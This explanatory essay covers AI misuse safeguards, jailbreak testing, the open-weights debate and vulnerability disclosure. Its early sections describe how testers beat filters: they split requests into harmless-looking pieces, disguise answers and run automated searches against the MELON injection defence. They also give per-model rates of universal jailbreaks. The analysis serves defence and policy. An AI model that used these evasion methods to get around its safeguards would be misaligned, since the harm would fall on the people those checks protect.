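Developers usually combine several safeguards. Anthropic lists four kinds for Fable 5: access controls, training the model to refuse, filters during a conversation, and later checks for patterns of misuse. Bans and later checks limit what an attacker can learn, while the others are meant to stop individual requests.

Extra filters add less protection if they miss the same attacks as the existing ones. When two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% do if they miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues could still get attacks past several filters combined, though they thought filters were worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

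Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, show how much the choice of test matters. In Anthropic's comparison, the first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The company then offered rewards for getting answers to eight forbidden questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part over a week in February 2025 and sent more than 300,000 messages. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

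Further testing found that attackers could break a request into pieces that looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer. Filters that checked the request and the reply separately missed both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with filters that read the reply together with the request. In their final system, a detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and refers about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate language model. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The two layers made less similar judgements than a pair of separate language models did, which makes combining their scores more useful.

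Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack each version. They recorded a serious flaw when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Single filter for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
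| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and it refused only 0.05% of real customers' requests. It was also much cheaper to run than the others. But a rate calculated from a single flaw is uncertain. Even if the final system were no stronger than the previous generation, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time.

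The result also depends on who was testing. As with the final system, the paid testers found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage filter. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and it is a good reason to treat the final system's clean result cautiously.

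Even a successful attack may leave the attacker with a worse assistant. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions using two of these disguises, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who can't check the answers might be badly misled, though better disguises could reduce accuracy less.

Independent tests show that developers' safeguards differ greatly in strength. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and adapted them because developers quickly block exact copies. In July they tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as biology or hacking.

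| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the last two, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using this method would have to spend more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all. The experts mostly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Still, 77% of their combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones.

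Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to their target, so this was an easy test, and they describe the standard as a minimum. Failing the test is strong evidence that a safeguard is weak, but passing it isn't strong evidence that the safeguard would survive an adaptive attack. The low prices also matter to the developers who passed, because the attacker will take the cheapest branch, as in the clinic's attack tree. If Grok can give him what he needs, better safeguards on Fable 5 won't stop him.

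The AI Security Institute, whose testers adapt their attacks, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to the UK government. That is real progress, though several hours is not long for someone planning a serious attack.

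Developers also pay outsiders to keep looking for jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. These programmes test safeguards against attackers who adapt, because bounty hunters can revise their attacks after each reply. But the bounty hunters may not know how the safeguard works, and Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers the details of every defence. An unclaimed reward is also as hard to interpret as a red team's clean report, since the people who could find a jailbreak may have better-paid work.

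### Whether real attackers know this much

A fair objection is that most people who misuse a chatbot know much less than these tests assume. They haven't read the paper describing the filter and don't have a research team. The AI Security Institute says that its automated attack took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It also says Anthropic designed its filters to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. A safeguard that stops those attackers is useful even if the institute can break it.

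The results for MELON suggest that hiding a safeguard's design from attackers gives limited protection. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading. The attacker isn't supposed to know about the second run, but the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the method and 95% of the time with it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed against attackers who knew nothing about their particular safeguards.

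Attackers also need less skill than the objection implies, because one expert can find a jailbreak and post it online for anyone to copy. The developer can block the posted version, as Anthropic did with the technique Amazon reported, but people may use it in the meantime and others will try to modify it.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of a model with open weights. He has the model on his own computer, where no one can ban him, and he can alter the weights to remove the trained refusals. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute's red team said that defenders had made much less progress protecting open-weight models than closed ones.

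For a closed model, a developer can run the test twice, once with attackers who know only what a customer knows and once with attackers who have the full design. The first result is a better estimate of what will happen in the near term. The difference between the two shows how much of the protection comes from secrecy.

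## What AI developers should keep secret

Developers can rely on some secrets more safely than others. Of the five kinds below, only account credentials have all four properties of a good secret.

| Secret | Hard to guess? | Known to few? | Limited damage if lost? | Cheap to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account credentials | Yes, if random | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | Partly | No, since users can extract them | Yes, if they contain no other secrets | Yes |
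| Filter rules and thresholds | No, since attackers can experiment | Yes | Only if the filter is strong | Thresholds are, a whole filter less so |
| Safety test results | Partly, since outsiders can run their own tests | At first | Only if the developer has fixed the flaws | No |
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let staff and customers into a company's systems. If an employee accidentally posts one online, the company can cancel it within minutes, and whoever finds it can reach only what the account it unlocks could reach. A leak could do far more damage if that account can copy a model's weights, so very few accounts should have that power.

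A developer can rewrite its hidden instructions in an afternoon, but should write them as if they were public, because users may extract them. It may still keep them secret, perhaps to make its product harder to copy, as long as a leak would not be dangerous.

Attackers can work out a filter's rules by trial and error, but some rules contain a number that the developer can keep secret, almost like a key. Suppose a company reviews any account that reaches ten blocked requests. An attacker who learns this can stop at nine. If the company instead gives each account a random limit between 1 and 20, it can publish everything except the limits. An attacker who will accept only a 10% risk of review must then stop after two blocked requests, although the average limit has hardly changed. But 5% of honest customers with a single blocked request will also face a review, so the method suits a check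 by a person better than an automatic ban.

Safety tests may produce working attacks, and deciding when to publish those is a separate problem. The attacks' success rates are safer to release. An attacker might use them to find the weakest model, but independent testers already publish rankings of this kind, and hiding a bad score doesn't strengthen the safeguard. Customers also need the score to decide how far to trust the model.

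Companies also leak information. The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview when human error and a misconfigured content system exposed an unpublished blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. This leak did little harm because Anthropic announced the model about two weeks later anyway, but a leak of the model's weights would have been more serious.

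### Why weights make a poor key

Nobody can guess a model's billions of weights, and a company can keep them on machines that few employees control. But if somebody steals them, the thief's copy will still work even if the company changes every password or trains a new model. Weights are valuable in themselves, so losing them is more like losing jewellery than losing a house key, which becomes useless once the owner changes the lock.

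A company can keep model weights secret without relying on security through obscurity if the defences around them follow Kerckhoffs's principle. It should assume that a thief knows which data centre holds the weights, how staff log in and which alarms detect large downloads. The defences should still stop him unless he gets the right credentials. A company that counts on the thief not knowing where to look is relying on obscurity, as is one that hides the workings of a filter that would fail once people understood it.

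Stealing the weights also gets rid of the filters, bans and monitoring, which work only while requests pass through the developer's machines.

### Lessons from computer security

Hall and colleagues asked what AI developers could learn from the security profession's long argument about openness. They considered transparency generally, including training data and testing methods, and found three parallels.

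Both fields deal with systems too complicated to describe completely. Security engineers cope by writing threat models, in which they also state what a system does not protect against. Hall and colleagues think AI research has paid less attention to these negative guarantees. They want a specification clear enough that anyone who thought of a new threat could look up whether it was covered. For example, a chatbot's maker might state that its filters should stop a person working alone for a week, but that it makes no such promise about a team working for months. This would tell a hospital choosing a chatbot a lot while revealing little to an attacker.

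Both fields also need outsiders to find faults. Software companies used to threaten researchers who reported flaws, and some still do, but many now invite reports and pay for them. Hall and colleagues think AI companies are still at the earlier stage. The terms of service for many prominent AI products forbid or discourage looking for flaws, and some researchers have had to cut parts of their findings.

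The third parallel is the need for public trust. Most people can't judge an encryption scheme or an AI model, and often can't refuse one, because an employer, a police force or a welfare office has chosen it for them. They depend on auditors, standards bodies and regulators, who need information from the companies. Customers rarely demand this information and companies gain little by offering it, so Hall and colleagues suggest the law may have to require it.

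They also describe places where the comparison fails. A cipher's design is separate from the messages it protects, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and the model may reproduce some of it, so publishing the weights can expose private information. It is also less clear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw. If a model recites a patient's medical notes, the developer, the hospital and the patient all have an interest and may want different things. Fixing the flaw can also be difficult, because better protection for the training data can make the model perform worse.

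Another difference is that developers build models to do well on particular measures, and people tend to game a measure once they know it matters. Publishing the measure may therefore make the system less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security, which seems slightly too strong, since a bank's rules for spotting fraud have the same weakness. But a bank can explain most of its payment system without revealing those rules, whereas nobody can fully analyse a model without knowing what its developer trained it to maximise.

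Hall and colleagues' main case study, anonymisation, also illustrates a danger of publishing. AOL and Netflix removed the names from data about their users and released it, and researchers showed that they could still identify people. Other organisations became more careful because the researchers published their methods. But AOL and Netflix couldn't take the data back, just as a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

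### The dispute over open weights

Some developers publish their weights anyway, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. One reason is that this gives users independence. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that an organisation can run such a model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. It adds that the developer can't later change or withdraw the organisation's copy.

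This became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign hospital that relied on one of them would have lost access overnight, but it could have kept running its own copy of an open model. A week later, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that further regulation might restrict or ban open models too, perhaps by accident.

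Supporters of open weights also value outside scrutiny. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open models public goods, because they let many people contribute to development and safety work and let outsiders inspect choices made in training. Weights are harder to inspect than source code, since nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of numbers. But researchers can use them to study what happens inside a model, which they can't do through a chat window. AISI's researchers need weights for some of their safety work.

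The case against open models is that users can remove their safeguards and, as AISI points out, the developer can never withdraw the copies. The comparison with open-source software fails when the developer issues a fix. People who run open-source software usually want its security updates, but a criminal who runs an open model has no reason to install a version that refuses to help him.

Several recent open models hardly needed altering. The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same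 techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 also suggests that Z.ai's safeguards are weak.

Hall and colleagues compare worries about the misuse of AI with older arguments about encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Criminals use both, but security researchers have defended them because dissidents and journalists need the same protection. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is limited. One reason may be that Tor can't protect a dissident without also protecting a drug dealer, while an AI company that runs its own model can at least try to help one customer and refuse another, an option it gives up when it publishes the model's weights.

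How much harm follows when a model's weights get out is still in dispute. In autumn 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but not a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public sign that much had changed.

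After October's wave of serious vulnerabilities, including the PHP flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, though he thought it suited people who, like him, had expected a difficult period. He still thought that finding an exploit was only one step in an attack. He gave the example of a web page that the research group Epoch AI built using GLM-5.3. The page could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

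A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not know how an attacker got in. October's flaws are also weak evidence against open models, since people can find such flaws with closed ones. The cost of an attack is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost of each working Firefox exploit built with GLM-5.3 at roughly $1,000, about half that of Mythos Preview's Windows exploits, though the tests differed.

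Thinking Machines is trying to get around the dispute by studying whether a developer can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. A model that had never learned a dangerous skill wouldn't need a safeguard against it, although someone could still try to teach it the skill. Hacking may be especially hard to separate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill directly to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, which is what most programmers want from it.

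### How long withholding weights delays misuse

A company that keeps its weights private can only delay the day when anyone can download a similar model, because it can't stop another company from publishing one. Researchers estimate this delay by measuring how far open models trail closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of general ability. For each open model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

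Other researchers have measured hacking ability separately. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. AISI used its own tasks and simulated networks. It updated its July estimate in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The table's December lag runs from June, when Mythos 5 appeared, to November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

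| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Raschka's figures grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. The lag on the day an open model is released is a better measure of the delay, because anyone can have the model from then on. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that lag was 64 days. Withholding weights therefore seems to delay the spread of a given level of general ability by as little as two months, and of hacking ability by perhaps four to seven months.

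These estimates depend on the tests used, and an open model may catch up sooner on some tasks than on others. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have had equally good models in private before releasing them, which would give them longer to prepare. But the lag would fall to zero if any leading developer published the weights of its best model.

Whether a few months is long enough depends on how quickly a system's owner can repair it. A browser maker that issues weekly updates can send out about 26 in six months. But if a factory can update its controllers on only one fixed date each year, that date has a 50% chance of falling within a six-month delay and a 17% chance of falling within a two-month one. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) recommends putting systems that nobody can patch behind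 a strict, constantly updated firewall. The factory could set up such a firewall during the delay even if it couldn't fix the controllers.

### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders can use the delay better if they have the new model while attackers don't. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared its new model, Mythos Preview, could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. It therefore gave the model only to selected organisations. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised these organisations as much as $100 million worth of free use of the model, and said it would give another $4 million to groups that work on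 the security of open-source software.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is roughly 25 a week for each of about 50 partners over eight weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws was now the slow part, so the number found overstates how much safer the software had become. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access is better evidence that the programme helped.

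The head start was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues described it in September as similarly capable. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also restricted access at first, to selected security partners, but the model's weights were public by late September.

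Restricted access has the advantage that outsiders can use the model only with a credential, which the developer can cancel. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join, for a total of around 200. If each had a 1% chance of losing control of a login in a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 87%. Anthropic could close that account and see what the intruder had asked for. It couldn't take back an exploit the intruder had already obtained, but the intruder wouldn't have a copy of the model.

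Anthropic has kept a version of this arrangement. When it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it said they were the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Offering both versions should help a toxicologist whose employer qualifies, though perhaps not one who works alone.

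### Who chooses the defenders

Some observers suspected that the warnings about Mythos Preview were partly marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared them with OpenAI's 2019 publicity for GPT-2, an early model. That suspicion looks less plausible now, since AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

Schneier and David Lie made a better objection ten days after the launch, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and that it made sense to let the largest software makers patch first. But they objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, the people who suffered would have had no say in the decision.

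Schneier and Lie also doubted that 50 companies had enough expertise. Language models do best on software like the code in their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux kernel. They probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controllers and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness there, so Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists in these fields to have access too. Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed this by adding organisations in power, water and healthcare, but Anthropic still decided which organisations got access.

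Schneier and Lie also complained that Anthropic had published its model's successes without saying how often the model raised a false alarm. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but that figure doesn't measure how many reports are wrong. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 100 contain a flaw. A model that catches 95 of the flaws but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions will produce 590 reports, and only 16% will identify real flaws. A company would need to know the false alarm rate to decide how many engineers to assign to the reports.

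Schneier and Lie called for independent audits, funded access for researchers, and rules making companies publish overall performance figures. None of these requires a company to release its weights or any working exploit. They also expected regulation eventually. The restrictions on Fable 5 in June support their view that regulation would be hard to get right. An independent audit might have established beforehand whether weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic says they can.

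Wider access carries a risk, because each new organisation brings more people who could misuse the model or lose a password. But Anthropic can still admit some specialists it is unsure about, because it can correct a bad choice of partner by closing an account, whereas it couldn't reverse a decision to publish the weights.

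## When and how to disclose a discovered attack

In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, picked two of the locks the British trusted most. In July he opened a Chubb Detector lock on a vault door in Westminster in 25 minutes. Two days later he started on a padlock that had hung in the window of Joseph Bramah's shop in Piccadilly since 1790, above which was an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it without the key. Gostev, of the security firm Kaspersky, recounts that Hobbs needed 51 hours over 16 days.

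Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* records that nobody had attempted the Bramah lock before Hobbs, so its 61 years in the window had proved very little. The lock also lacked at least three of the firm's later improvements. Once Hobbs had come forward, Bramah's firm couldn't add them without seeming to prepare a special lock for the test, but it added them afterwards and renewed the challenge.

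Critics asked whether it was responsible to explain the weaknesses of locks that the whole country used. Hobbs had a commercial reason to do it, because he had come to London to sell a New York firm's locks. His defence, published in 1853 in Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, was that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew far more than the book could teach them, and that honest people needed to know which locks were weak. A professor at King's College London, whom the book's editor had consulted, also expected that exposing the defects would push inventors to fix them.

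The first part of this defence, the factual claim about thieves, may have been only half true. Plenty of burglars could pick a cheap lock, but few can have had 51 hours alone with a Bramah padlock, and they all learned from Hobbs's success that it could be picked. The makers also couldn't do much about the locks already on people's doors. Anyone who discovers an attack still has to judge what attackers already know and how quickly the owners can make repairs.

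### Silence, publication and deadlines

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a records program that the clinic and many others have bought. If she tells nobody, the maker has no reason to act. If she tells the maker in confidence and sets no date for publication, it has a reason to fix the flaw but can delay indefinitely.

She could instead publish everything at once, which is called *full disclosure*. This puts the most pressure on the maker, because its customers know about the flaw too. The clinic could also protect itself by switching off the affected page. But attackers learn of the flaw on the same day, before anyone has a fix.

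*Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes after a period for repair. Anyone else who learns of the flaw in the meantime is under an *embargo*, an agreement to say nothing until a set date. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that passes on reports of flaws, has traditionally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, made 90 days the best-known standard, with 7 days for a flaw that attackers are already using. The security company depthfirst follows a 90-day timeline modelled on Google's. According to its *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an engineer checks each report before it goes out, and the maker also receives a working demonstration and a suggested fix.

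A deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, because it would rather announce a flaw along with the fix than have someone else announce the flaw without one. This works only if the maker believes that the researcher will publish on time. Even then, some makers waste the time, as Anderson's quarrelling vendor did. A shorter deadline increases the pressure but may produce a hasty fix that breaks something else, while a longer one gives other people more time to find the flaw.

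### When disclosure reduces the damage

The choice depends on numbers the researcher can only guess, but an example shows which ones matter. Suppose the program runs on 100,000 machines. If a criminal finds the flaw and nobody else knows, he will break into 10,000 of them before anyone notices. If the researcher publishes at once, attackers will break into 5,000 before customers can install a fix.

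If she gives the maker three months, attackers will break into only 1,000 machines during the patch gap. There is also some chance that a criminal will find the flaw during those three months, in which case he will have time to break into another 2,500. The table shows the expected number of machines lost within a year.

| Chance that a criminal would find the flaw within a year | Silence | Immediate publication | Coordinated disclosure |
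|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 600 | 5,000 | 1,040 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,140 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,510 |

Silence does the least harm in the first row, and coordinated disclosure does the least in the other two. The two options do equal harm when the chance is about 11%. Immediate publication is never the least harmful option here, but it would be if the maker ignored private reports.

The break-even point depends on how many machines attackers can break into during the patch gap. If they could break into 3,000 instead of 1,000, disclosure would be worthwhile only if the chance of a criminal finding the flaw were above about 32%. AI raises that chance by helping criminals find flaws for themselves, which is a reason to disclose. But it also raises the number of machines they can break into, by helping them turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, which is a reason not to disclose.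 The table covers only one year, and the risk of staying silent keeps growing after that, while a fix is permanent.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Eric Rescorla doubted in 2004 that looking for flaws was worthwhile. He compared flaws found first by an honest researcher with flaws found first by a criminal. In both cases the flaw eventually becomes public, and attackers then go after machines without the fix. The honest researcher spares users only the earlier period, in which the criminal would have exploited the flaw secretly. Even this benefit is small if a program has so many flaws that a criminal would probably never find that one, and Rescorla found little evidence in the vulnerability records he studied that flaws were running out.

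Andy Ozment replied the following year that people do find the same flaws. About 8% of the flaws in a sample from Microsoft's security bulletins had more than one independent finder. In 2006 he and Stuart Schechter studied flaws reported over seven and a half years in 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. Of these flaws, 62% had been there since the start of that period, and reports of these old flaws were becoming less frequent. The old flaws did seem to be running out, but slowly, since the median one lasted at least 2.6 years.

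Two studies in 2017 measured rediscovery. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group that had kept the exploits secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws those exploits used. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library, and estimated that someone else independently found between 15% and 20% of them within a year.

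The break-even point in the example lies between these two results, so a researcher's decision to disclose or stay silent would depend on which study she relied on. Neither study measures exactly what she needs to know. RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, so it would have missed a foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported, mostly in popular products that attract many bug hunters. A second finder who reports the flaw does no harm. Criminals' rate of rediscovery could be higher or lower than either figure.

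Both studies also describe a time when skilled people did most of the searching. Willison (2026) reports that the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, told a web forum that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. That is roughly 240 times the earlier monthly rate. About three-quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention. More searching should make rediscovery more common, unless each searcher finds something different.

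An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that searchers who use different models often find different flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security vendor Echo gave three models the same code from three widely used open-source projects and the same instructions for hunting flaws. The models were GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. They produced 446 findings, and 121 distinct potential issues remained after Echo removed repeats and false alarms.

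| Models that found the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1% |
| Two | 20 | 17% |
| Only one | 100 | 83% |

This shows that a company can't assume its own scan has found whatever an attacker's scan will find. A flaw found by one model would usually have escaped the other two, but that doesn't necessarily support Rescorla, because many searches can together find nearly every flaw even if any two rarely find the same one. If each search has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, two searches will both find it only 1% of the time, yet at least one of 50 will find it 99.5% of the time. Echo's searches cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM, so one attacker could easily afford all three.

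The test doesn't show how often two people find the same flaw when they use the same model, which may be the more common case. The issues were also only potential. Echo tried to demonstrate 55 that the models had rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 at high severity. Echo didn't name the projects, because their makers were still fixing them, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Echo also sells security products, so it has some interest in concluding that one model isn't enough.

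Niels Provos, a veteran security researcher, thinks defenders should assume that attackers can find the same flaws. In 1998 he added code to OpenBSD that could let a remote attacker crash the system. The flaw survived all the auditing that Ozment and Schechter had studied and went unnoticed for 27 years, until Mythos Preview found it in April 2026. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) describes how he then found it again using two weaker Anthropic models and the open-weights GLM 5.1. He reports that an audit costs between tens of dollars and a few hundred. Knowing that a flaw exists makes it easier to find again, but attackers have the same advantage once rumours of a discovery spread.

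### Embargoes that leak

Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping the flaw private while programmers repair it. That is difficult for open-source projects, because their programmers often discuss a proposed fix in public before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that when his community did this in August 2026, his website began to receive suspicious requests within about ten minutes. The requests contained disguised file paths, of the kind attackers use to reach files outside a site's public folder. The discussion normally takes a few days, and a release within a week or two used to be soon enough.

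He took this to mean that automated programs were watching public code for fixes. Websites receive many such requests anyway, so the timing may have been partly a coincidence. His stronger evidence is that his own AI agents, given only a rough idea of the flaw, found a way to exploit it before the public fix was available. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Schneier (2026) concluded in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that a "mere rumor" of an exploit is enough for an AI agent to find it.

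If that is right, an embargo can fail without anyone leaking the details. The name of the affected component or an unusual burst of activity by its programmers may be enough to reveal the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants projects to write and release fixes faster. Meanwhile, getting the catalogue number that identifies a flaw has become slower. The rclone maintainer used to wait two or three days for one and now waits three or four weeks.

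The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how an embargo can break down. The flaws leaked one day before the planned announcement (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Their catalogue numbers had got out, and the project brought its fixes forward to 21 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*). The PHP Foundation, which pays for work on the language, accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

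The leak can't explain every attempt to exploit the flaws. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the fixes came out. Amazon recorded one four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ, and therefore before the leak became public. Either somebody had found a flaw independently, or word had spread quietly among the people under embargo. The slow repair made both more likely. The Foundation said that work on one of the flaws had taken months because it made decisions by consensus and had too few specialists.

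A project can reduce these risks by telling fewer people, but then fewer companies will be ready to install the fix the day it comes out. It can also shorten the private period if it has enough programmers to write and test the fix in time. A 90-day deadline made sense when a second discovery within 90 days was unlikely, but it now looks long for a flaw that an AI search could find for $22.

Owners can also prepare defences that don't depend on when they hear about a flaw. Provos recommends letting servers make outgoing connections only to approved addresses. In the December 2021 attacks on Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, the serious intruders first got a server to run their instructions and then had it download more of their software. A server that couldn't reach their machines was much less use to them, whether or not its owner had installed the fix. Provos estimates that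 this and two other controls, hardware login keys and a list of approved programs, would have impeded about 65% of the breaches in a set of public reports he studied. He advises companies on such controls, so the figure needs an independent check. But such a defence would reduce the losses in every column of the table.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

All of this assumes that somebody can repair the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders, and could not assume that disclosure would do the same in AI. Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether people outside the scientific community would make the discovery anyway, which was Hobbs's argument about rogues. It also depends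 on whether an adequate defence is possible.

Software is an easy case on the second point, because a maker can write one fix and send it to millions of machines within days. In biology, a paper that explained how to make a virus more contagious would help defenders much less. After scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, companies took nearly eleven months to get the first vaccine authorised. That was extraordinarily fast, and vaccinating most people took far longer. There may also be no defence against the more contagious virus. Few criminals could discover such a method themselves, so they would learn much more from the paper than burglars learned from Hobbs's book.

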